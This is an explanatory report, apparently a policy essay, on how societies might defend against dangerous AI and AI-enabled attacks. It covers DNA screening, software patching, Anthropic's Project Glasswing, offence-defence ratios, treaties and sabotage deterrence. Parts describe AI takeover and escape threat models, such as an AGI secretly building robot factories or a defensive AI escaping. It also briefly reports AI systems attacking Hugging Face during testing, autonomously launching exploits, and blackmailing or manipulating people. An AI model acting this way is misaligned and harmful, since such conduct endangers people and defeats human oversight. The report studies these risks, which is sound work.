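IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This supports the idea that uncertainty deters criminals. The comparison is less reassuring about pandemics, because halving car theft helps a city a lot, but a single successful biological attack could kill millions. A terrorist may also care less about arrest than a car thief does.

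Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to screening customers who order genes. In one study, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. For a typical gene order of $70 to $210, AI assistance cuts the cost of the check from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. Suppliers still gain almost nothing from screening if their competitors skip it, so many of them want a law requiring it.

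Screening requirements in the United States, China and the EU would cover about 69% of suppliers if every supplier there complied. Reaching 80% would require suppliers in other countries to screen too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market may persuade them to do so without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

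### Detecting and containing an outbreak

If somebody releases a dangerous virus anyway, the remaining defences work much as they would against a natural one. Disease detection depends on hospitals and laboratories that look for unusual infections and share what they find. They don't have to test everybody. If one person in a thousand in a city is infected, a random sample of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. But somebody must be testing in that city, with a test that can recognise the pathogen.

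Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. When infections double every five days, acting 20 days sooner means facing one-sixteenth as many cases. Early detection only helps if health agencies can respond, so they need protective equipment and treatments ready.

The same mask can work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, but governments have to buy protective equipment in advance and be able to distribute it quickly. How much protection is needed to stop an outbreak depends on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 1.8, equipment that blocks half of all infections lowers it to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. If R is 3, the same equipment lowers it only to 1.5, so the disease keeps spreading, although more slowly. Even then, the equipment could keep doctors and power-station staff at work until a vaccine arrives.

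Vaccines can end an outbreak, but many people have to take them. In the simplest model, a perfect vaccine stops the spread once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is vaccinated, which is 67% when R is 3. If the vaccine prevents only 90% of infections, the share rises to 74%. Lower coverage still protects many of the people who are vaccinated.

Getting vaccines to that many people is slow. IFP notes that even the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Nobody can make a vaccine for a new virus until someone has identified it, so the most useful early work is on factories that can switch products quickly and on vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Toner recommends both. Gronvall, who supports screening, also wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness,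 which would help against natural pandemics too.

### Finding and installing software repairs

To defend software, the company that maintains it has to find flaws and write repairs, and every organisation that runs it has to install them. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but installing repairs still depends on whether an organisation such as a hospital has technical staff, can manage with its machines switched off for a while, and knows about all the old computers it still runs.

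Fixing the DNA-screening software was quick, partly because only a few companies make it. Fixes to widely used software can take much longer to reach everyone. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm spread through the same flaw and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the fix.

If 10,000 hospitals need a repair and half of those still without it install it each month, 625 are still exposed after four months and about 78 after seven. Real organisations vary more than this, and those that delay longest are often the least able to cope with an attack.

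Partial coverage is more useful here than in DNA screening. Every hospital that installs a repair protects its own patients, even if other hospitals do nothing. The exceptions are systems that many others depend on, such as a power grid or a company that runs software for hundreds of clinics. For these, Bernardi and colleagues recommend remedies as well as repairs, including backup power for hospitals and regular practice restarting a grid after an attack.

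In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems. They propose that experts use AI to test these systems for weaknesses, and that bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) extend well beyond technology companies' products. Technology companies already do much of this for themselves, so public money would probably achieve more elsewhere.

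### Which defences fit into the lag

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at cyberattacks, which gives a rough value for L. The lag may be different for biology. For each piece of work, the table shows F = D − L, the time between when the work would have to begin and when the capability reaches the frontier.

| Defence | Time needed | Head start if the lag is 4 months | Head start if the lag is 7 months |
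|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a finished repair in 94% of hospitals, at the rate assumed above | 4 months | None | None |
| Phasing in the new US screening policy | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Writing and phasing in that policy | 29 months | 25 months | 22 months |
| Meeting the 2030 target for DNA suppliers | About 3 years | 32 months | 29 months |

The 11 months are the 340 days that the US government has allowed for its policy to take full effect. The 29 months run from May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new policy, to October 2027.

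Of these measures, software repairs can be installed within the lag, but only if somebody has already found the flaw and written the repair. Updates to a list of dangerous DNA sequences might also be made in time if suppliers already screen. Work on laws, stockpiles, factories and replacing old hospital computers has to begin earlier, based on a forecast. For biology, the trial with novices suggests that governments should already treat the forecast as good enough to act on.

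The lag is longer for a builder who can't download a model. If that builder is held to a hundredth of the leaders' compute, the delay estimated earlier is about 31 months, which is just enough time for a policy like the American one. But the delay disappears if any developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think policy should aim at resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Early warning systems, better technical skills in government and whistleblower protection would be useful even if their expectations about AI proved wrong. They also favour open models and competition, but concede that these could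 make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

They oppose nonproliferation partly because it depends on a single barrier. One leak, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could break that barrier before anyone has prepared other defenses. Nonproliferation can also create new weaknesses. If a few companies supply everybody's AI, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s.

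Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence comes from software. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But these tools only find flaws, whereas recent models can build complete attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI may temporarily favour attackers and that restricting access could help in the short run. They would use that time to strengthen defences, because open models are only months behind.

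Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done so little because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Staffing in DNA screening supports this explanation. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and nobody who works full-time on benchtop machines.

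*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if it suffered less damage from AI accidents and misuse. A government that believed this would have a self-interested reason to invest in defence without waiting for other countries to agree.

### Too many targets and weapons

Supporters of nonproliferation answer that the list of things to defend is endless. *How powerful AIs get cheap* predicts that future AI will enable many kinds of attack that are easier to carry out than to stop, so defences will fail once too many people have such AI. Even a society with an independent 95% chance of being ready for each of 20 kinds of attack would have only a 36% chance of being ready for all of them.

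Some weapons might also be so destructive that no society could safely adapt to them by trial and error. Controlling their ingredients is one alternative, but a weapon's cost has little to do with how many people it can kill. If the ingredients were cheap and common, governments might have to inspect every laboratory in the world, which could be as intrusive as controlling AI. Even a perfect defence takes time to install, and somebody has to keep the capability from spreading until then.

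This last argument is hard to dispute, and Toner accepts a version of it by supporting delays. But restrictions may be impossible to enforce even if they are needed. If open models stay close behind, a permanent restriction could fail just when a society that relied on it had the fewest other defences. The argument about destructive weapons is also much more convincing for pandemics than for most cyberattacks, because a hospital can usually restore its computers after an attack.

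Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. NIST is supposed to test suppliers of synthetic DNA as the new American policy takes effect. If most of them refuse to fill the test orders by late 2027, it will show that a government can secure a control point within a few years of deciding to. If most still ship them, the case for restricting AI models that help with biology will be stronger, at least until screening improves.

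For software, the release of GLM-5.3 offers a natural experiment, since anyone can now download a model nearly as good at building attacks as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Investigators could compare how quickly hospitals and power companies patched their systems, and how much damage attacks did, before and after the release. A brief rise in damage followed by a fall would suggest that defenders can catch up. If damage kept rising even among organisations that patched promptly, faster patching would not be enough.

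Both sides would also benefit from knowing how many weapons have no affordable defence. Specialists could estimate the cost and time needed to protect against each threat, and keep the results private to avoid helping attackers. If only a few weapons had no affordable defence, narrow restrictions on the models and materials that help to make them might be justified. If there were dozens, and each required only common materials, defending the targets could not replace control over who has the AI.

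## Using stronger AI to defend against AI built by others

Repairing software and preparing for outbreaks take a lot of skilled labour, and AI could supply much of it. Some people therefore hope that careful builders can protect everyone by keeping more compute and better models than those who build dangerous systems. The careful builders' AI could detect and block attacks, or outcompete the dangerous systems for money, chips and influence so that they never become strong enough to pose a serious threat.

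Defending with stronger AI doesn't require an unwilling builder to consent or to let inspectors into its data centre, but it depends on three conditions. First, the defenders' AI has to be aligned. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and a stronger defensive system that escaped could do far more damage. Second, people have to trust the system enough to let it act on its own, because an attack may be over before a committee has approved a response. Third, defence can't take so many more resources than attack that the defenders lose their advantage.

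### When safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an optimistic version of this argument in 2023. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, even if the effort to prevent one hardly grew.

His argument begins with the possibility that AI of roughly human ability is easy to align. Such systems learn human concepts from huge amounts of text, and developers can use some fairly simple checks, such as training one AI to argue that another is dangerous, attacking their own models to expose bad behaviour, or training on a model's internal states. If checks like these work and cost little, most builders will use them, and aligned systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Differences in computing power would widen the gap. If each copy of a model needs ten chips, a company with 100,000 chips can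 run 10,000 copies, while a person with ten chips can run one.

Karnofsky then asks what these aligned systems could do about the dangerous AI that somebody will eventually build. They might find a cheap alignment method that also works for more capable AI, and nearly everyone would then adopt it. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments agree to monitor AI development. Or they might secure software so well that an extremely capable AI can't break out of its computer. Any of these would make dangerous AI rare, and the safe systems could use their greater numbers to keep it rare.

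Karnofsky considers three objections: AI might quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, human-level ability might come with ambitious aims, or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few unsafe systems are enough. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but the plan works only if all three are wrong. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that all are wrong would be only about 22% (0.6^3), which is still compatible with his modest claim of more than 10%.

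Karnofsky also points out that few capable people want mass destruction, and that a misaligned AI has less reason to attack if it expects to lose. The second point is reassuring about an AI that wants power, but not about a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind losing. His argument is therefore stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Counting the defending AIs can also overstate how strong the defense is, because 10,000 copies of one model may all miss the same attack.

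### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect that whoever controls most of the world's resources will continue to. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of those resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, all 100 parties should end up with equal shares, so humans would keep 99% of the total.

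The argument depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same kind of trades for its owners. The influence humans gain this way must also be flexible, meaning they can decide later what to use it for.

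Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build highly capable AI but can't align it, building it is a good strategy only for someone whose goals match the AI's.

Several other exceptions arise because people have needs that machines don't. An AI could threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. It could also manipulate people into wanting something else, which would change what their own AI does for them. People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. If the AI invests everything in future influence and humans invest only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%.

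A minority may also gain from strategies that a majority would not want to copy. It could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, or use productive methods that risk killing everyone. Christiano didn't expect such risky methods to matter much, because killing everyone on purpose seemed much easier than doing it by accident. Systems with simple, explicit goals might also cooperate with one another more easily than people do.

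The remaining four exceptions have less to do with defence. Values may drift from one generation to the next, institutions may pursue goals that no person chose, some ideologies may spread more easily than others, and our civilisation may be in a simulation, which could change what strategies work best.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He adds that a majority can often stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying it. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that an AI under human control would go along with its owner's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the owner could give the AI an instruction as broad as to gain influence and keep the owner in control of that influence, and leave the details to the AI.

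A bigger problem in a world with many builders is that strategy-stealing protects people's share of the future but not their lives. The majority could keep 99% of the world's resources and still lose a billion people to an engineered virus, and making another virus would not cure anyone. The exceptions for fragility and recklessness also matter more as the number of builders grows, because one reckless builder is enough. Another commenter wondered how humans would come to control 99% in the first place. The argument helps only if most builders solve alignment before unaligned AI gets a large share.

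### A hidden build-up and a first strike

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic, even without assuming that any AI disobeys its owner. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because obedience seems easier to build than good values and partly because the people in charge like power. Herd thinks the owners of these AGIs probably won't stop others from building their own, because they would have to use fairly ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects, and might lose their nerve or fear starting a nuclear war. More and more people would then own AGIs that can improve themselves.

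Eventually one owner orders an AGI to hide and build up its strength. It sets up factories where robots make more robots, underground or even away from Earth if necessary, and uses them to improve itself and invent new weapons. Better network security doesn't stop this, because the AGI avoids the networks defenders watch. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so every owner has a reason to attack before the others do. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the others) played only once, with more players joining all the time.

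A reader of Herd's essay objected that it contradicts itself. If the first attacker wins, the first AGI should also be able to win, and could prevent all rivals. If preventing rivals is too hard even for the first AGI, a later attacker can't keep its victory either, because somebody will build a new AI that displaces it. Herd agreed but replied that an act can be possible and still very difficult. Stopping rivals might require so much violence that responsible owners keep putting it off until the worst owner acts.

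This reply supports a weaker version of the argument, in which the winner is the first owner who is both strong enough and ruthless enough. But a leader doesn't lose the lead by declining to attack, and the attacker still has to grow faster than the defenders without being noticed.

Suppose the defenders have 1,000 times the resources of a hidden project, and the project can win once it has a tenth of what they have. It must grow 100-fold relative to them. If the project's resources double every two months and the defenders' double every six, the ratio of its resources to theirs doubles every three months, and it needs about 20 months to win. If a hundredth of their resources were enough, it would need about 10 months. If both sides grow at the same rate, the project never reaches either threshold.

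Christiano's argument suggests that the defenders could match the project's growth, since robot factories would work for them too. But they might be unwilling to if it meant breaking laws or skipping safety checks. They would also have to know that such growth was possible, and an owner who discovered the method first might keep it secret.

Other readers doubted that attackers have such a large advantage, at least outside biology. After the discussion, Herd thought a handful of governments with such systems might coexist for a while, though not indefinitely. Herd hoped the first governments to have them would agree to stop anyone else from building AGI.

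### How much stronger the defenders must be

Karnofsky and Herd disagree partly about the offence-defence balance, which is how much it costs to attack compared with how much it costs to defend. Let k be the cost of defending against an attack divided by the cost of making it. If the attackers have resources A, the defenders need resources D such that

D > kA

Attackers can put all their resources into an attack, but defenders also have businesses to run and customers to serve. If defenders spend only a fraction x of their resources on defence, the condition becomes xD > kA. The table shows the share of the world's resources that defenders need to meet this condition.

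| Cost of defence relative to attack (k) | Share needed if they spend everything on defence | Share needed if they spend a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A 99% majority, as in Christiano's example, is therefore enough only if k is below 99, or below about 10 if the defenders spend a tenth of what they have. In a case nearer the present, suppose an attacker has 10,000 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If the owners of the rest use 1% of theirs for defence, about 200,000 chips, that is enough as long as k is below 20.

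Better models add to this advantage. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much compute (6^(4/12)). This is much smaller than a k of 100, so most of the advantage would have to come from quantity.

Quality matters more when a strong model can do something that weaker ones can't do at all. The security company Hacktron tested this with an attack on PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The attack has to be adjusted for each new target. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, frontier models adjusted it in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow.

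The formula also treats all resources as interchangeable. A defender with a thousand times as many chips can design a vaccine sooner, but still needs other resources to vaccinate people.

### Software, biology and physical attack

Software is the most promising field for defenders, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy and developers can search their code for flaws before releasing it, when attackers can't yet see it. Searching has also become cheap. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model produced 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. That is about $1,279 per attack, whereas the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one.

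The value of k depends mostly on what happens after someone finds a flaw. If a software maker also pays $1,279 to find it, then spends $5,000 to write and test a repair, k is about 5. But if 10,000 organisations must then each spend $100 to install the repair, the total is over $1 million and k is nearly 800.

Attackers may also have costs for each victim. Hackaday reports that attacks on Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, need a custom setup for every target. If each setup costs $1,000, an attacker who wants to hit all 10,000 organisations must spend about $10 million, and k falls to 0.1. An attacker who needs only one victim pays for one setup, and k is still over 400, because the defenders don't know which organisation to protect. AI should help defenders a good deal against mass attacks, but less against someone who wants to shut down one particular power grid.

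In biology, the attacker has an advantage because a virus reproduces itself. If an attack costs $1 million and protecting 8 billion people costs $10 each, the ratio of defense cost to attack cost, k, is 80,000. Almost no lead in AI would make up for that. Defenders can lower the ratio greatly by stopping the attacker earlier, for example at a DNA supplier, where an AI-assisted customer check costs little more than a dollar.

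otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, rate biology as strongly favouring attack at present and software as moderately favouring it. They suggest that AI could help biological defence through faster detection and vaccines that spread from person to person. Vaccines like these would copy themselves as a virus does, but people might not accept them and the law might not allow them.

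For physical attack, otto.barten and Martin think the balance depends on the situation. Drones and interceptors both take materials and factories, so neither side can copy its equipment for free. If a drone costs $1,000 and stopping it costs $3,000, defenders who know the target must spend 3 times as much as the attacker (k = 3). If they don't know which of 100 sites the attacker will choose and must protect them all equally, they must spend 300 times as much (k = 300). An attacker who needs thousands of drones has to build or buy them, which gives the defenders a chance to notice.

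These ratings are speculative, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. Their "single domain theorem" is more important: if attackers can win in one field that is enough for a takeover by itself, success in the others won't protect the defenders. An attacker will look for the field with the highest k. Herd commented on their post that such defences might work against AGI for months or years, but not against a system that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level.

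### Letting the defenders' AI act

Attackers can let an AI system act without checking its work, since they may lose little if an attempt fails. A defender who does the same could break a hospital's computers with a faulty repair. But having people check everything gives up much of the speed that makes AI useful. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* (Hindustan Times) that defenders who rely on manual effort risk falling behind. Google has an interest in this conclusion, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes its own AI defence product.

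Some companies are beginning to let customers decide whether to install AI-written security fixes before engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, offers this choice to paying customers, who can weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of a faulty fix.

Legal limits may be harder to remove. A company's AI can defend its own computers, but it generally can't break into somebody else's to shut down a dangerous system. otto.barten and Martin point out that AI working for the police could act only after somebody broke the law, and only within its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but the target might treat this as an act of war. A hostile AI isn't bound by these limits, so it can steal money, take over servers and blackmail people. Defenders have other advantages,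 such as lawful access to money, staff and public communications, and help from the authorities, but these are most useful against an attack that people have already noticed.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a real-world test of whether a lead in AI helps defenders. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted hacking model described earlier, so that they could fix their software before others had a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

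Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details that outsiders would need to check its results. Anthropic said it withheld them because publishing a flaw before people have installed the fix would help attackers.

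Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use, with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
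| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, so some may not be real. Many were also recent, and their repairs may still be on the way. Even so, the backlog is large. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 repairs on the same page, so maintainers made 208 more in roughly two months. At this pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take about three and a half years.

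Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts even fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger has differed from Anthropic's totals since at least September, and Garrity suspects that the company doesn't review the ledger carefully enough.

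Many of the reports also seem less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, judged them to be. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. Outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix as confirmed. Each bad report takes up a volunteer's time, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

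Companies that own their code have done much better than volunteers at repairing flaws. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. According to Hackaday, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, a record it credits to AI. This roughly fits the cost ratio, since a company with paid engineers can repair a discovered flaw much more easily than a volunteer who receives hundreds of reports.

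The head start was also short, as GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Glasswing began. Around that time, Anthropic had found about 26,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 421. Many of the rest were probably duplicates, minor or not real, but early access to a model did not give maintainers enough time to deal with the flaws it found. Paying engineers to check reports and write fixes would probably have helped maintainers more than giving another 150 organisations access.

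### What attackers gained

Attackers can use an AI system to compare a program before and after an update, work out which flaw the update removed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a system doing this on an unprotected server, apparently without human help. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many victims there were or show that the system's own attacks had obtained the data.

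Early access can increase the danger for a while, because a published fix helps attackers find the flaw, and systems remain exposed until people install it. For example, Anthropic found a flaw that could give an attacker control of some Linux servers over the internet. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October 2026, but two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still lacked the fix on 31 October. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be reachable through the flaw, and saw strangers apparently searching for vulnerable ones. Hackaday had seen no mass attack by early November.

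Attackers can sometimes act before a repair is released. Somebody tried to exploit the PHP flaw four days before public disclosure, according to Hacktron, and details of Java4Shell also leaked early. The more people who know about a flaw in advance, the harder it is to keep secret, which is a reason to limit early access even among defenders.

Google also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no fix yet, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. A single month may be unusual, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without Glasswing. But by late October the US government had listed only 26 Microsoft flaws as exploited that year, out of more than 4,000 the company had disclosed. The list covers only attacks that someone has noticed, but it suggests that attackers were using a small fraction of the flaws AI had helped to find. Google added that the attackers'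 AI tools were fast but left traces that made them easier to catch, though it expected the tools to become stealthier.

Attackers can also use frontier models. The system that Google found used several, along with models running locally. Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts and resell the access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, an attacker can therefore use its best public model at a customer's expense.

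## Stopping other builders by treaty, sabotage or force

If defenders can't keep up with everyone who might build dangerous AI, the alternative is to keep the number of builders small. States could agree not to build it, or threaten to sabotage anyone who does. Some people have argued that the first successful project should use its AI to stop all the others. Each of these methods requires somebody to detect a forbidden project, decide that it is dangerous enough to stop, stop it, and deal with the consequences.

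Stopping every forbidden project gets harder as builders multiply, and missing one may be enough for a catastrophe. If states have a 90% chance of finding and stopping each project, independently of the others, they have an 81% chance of stopping both of two projects and a 35% chance of stopping all of ten. With 100 projects, the chance of stopping them all is close to zero, and even a 99% success rate per project would raise it only to 37%.

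### A treaty against superintelligence

The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a much more detailed version for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows exactly when AI will reach that level, they would halt development well before it, possibly for decades.

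Their main terms are:

- Training. Members ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Chips. Members keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Research. Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, or make the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery continues.
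- Outsiders. Countries that don't join get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4×10^24 operations to train. People could still use R1 itself.

The United States and China would have to join first and would run the treaty through a council where each has a veto. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow because of the two powers' influence, the offer of access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions if necessary. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty.

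To detect violations, members would combine their spying with interviews of researchers, monitoring of electricity use, and asylum for whistleblowers. They could also inspect suspicious sites up to 20 times a year in each country, with 24 hours' notice. The council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, which seems to let the United States or China block inspections of its own sites. The other country would have to rely on its own intelligence gathering, and would probably treat the refusal as a bad sign.

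A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include hacking a project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force. Any member may take such action on credible evidence, even against a country that never signed. The attacking member should normally try sanctions first, must announce what would end the attack, and may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate, but a target outside the treaty has made no such promise.

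A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It can still be attacked afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave to pursue superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons programme, and sanctions did not stop it. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, but their draft does not include it.

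### If some states refuse, or projects get smaller

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty can therefore survive a few refusals only if its members can hold back the countries that refuse. Withholding chips should work against a country that has few of them. It would do much less against a nuclear-armed country with large data centres, and attacking such a country could start a war.

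Progress in algorithms is a more general threat to the treaty. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^26 operations to train today. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, 16 chips, performs about 2×10^23 operations a year, 500 times too few. If the compute required falls 3-fold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after about 5.7 years of progress such a cluster could train the system in one year. At 6-fold a year, it could do so after 3.5 years. A treaty meant to last for decades therefore depends on the research ban at least as much as on the limits on chips.

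That ban is easier to enforce while few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and cite a common belief that only hundreds are critical to progress at the frontier. Inspectors could interview most of these people regularly. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a completely different approach to AI. Interviews would be even less useful if AI systems could do the research. Scher and colleagues want a halt before such systems exist, because they could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on chips.

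### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have agreed to much less than this. At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both sides. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the United States will not be "putting on brakes" because it leads China by at least a year.

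In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Bessent said this would not affect the two countries' competition in AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would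 monitor compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

The Shenzhen agreement extends an earlier one. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

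None of these agreements limits what anyone may train. They resemble the first steps of the gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch, such as secure communication between officials. Another early step is for each country to notify the other before its largest training runs, which neither has promised to do. An incident channel would do nothing about a builder in a third country, but it could still help if an AI system escaped from one country and attacked the other, because a prompt warning might persuade the victim that the attack was not deliberate.

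### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff analogous to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to gain a monopoly on power through superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

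Rivals would detect a project mainly through espionage, such as hacking researchers' phones and office messages. They would then decide whether the project was a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service. If they chose to act, they could start with covert sabotage that makes training failures seem accidental, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally use missiles. Beyond that, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

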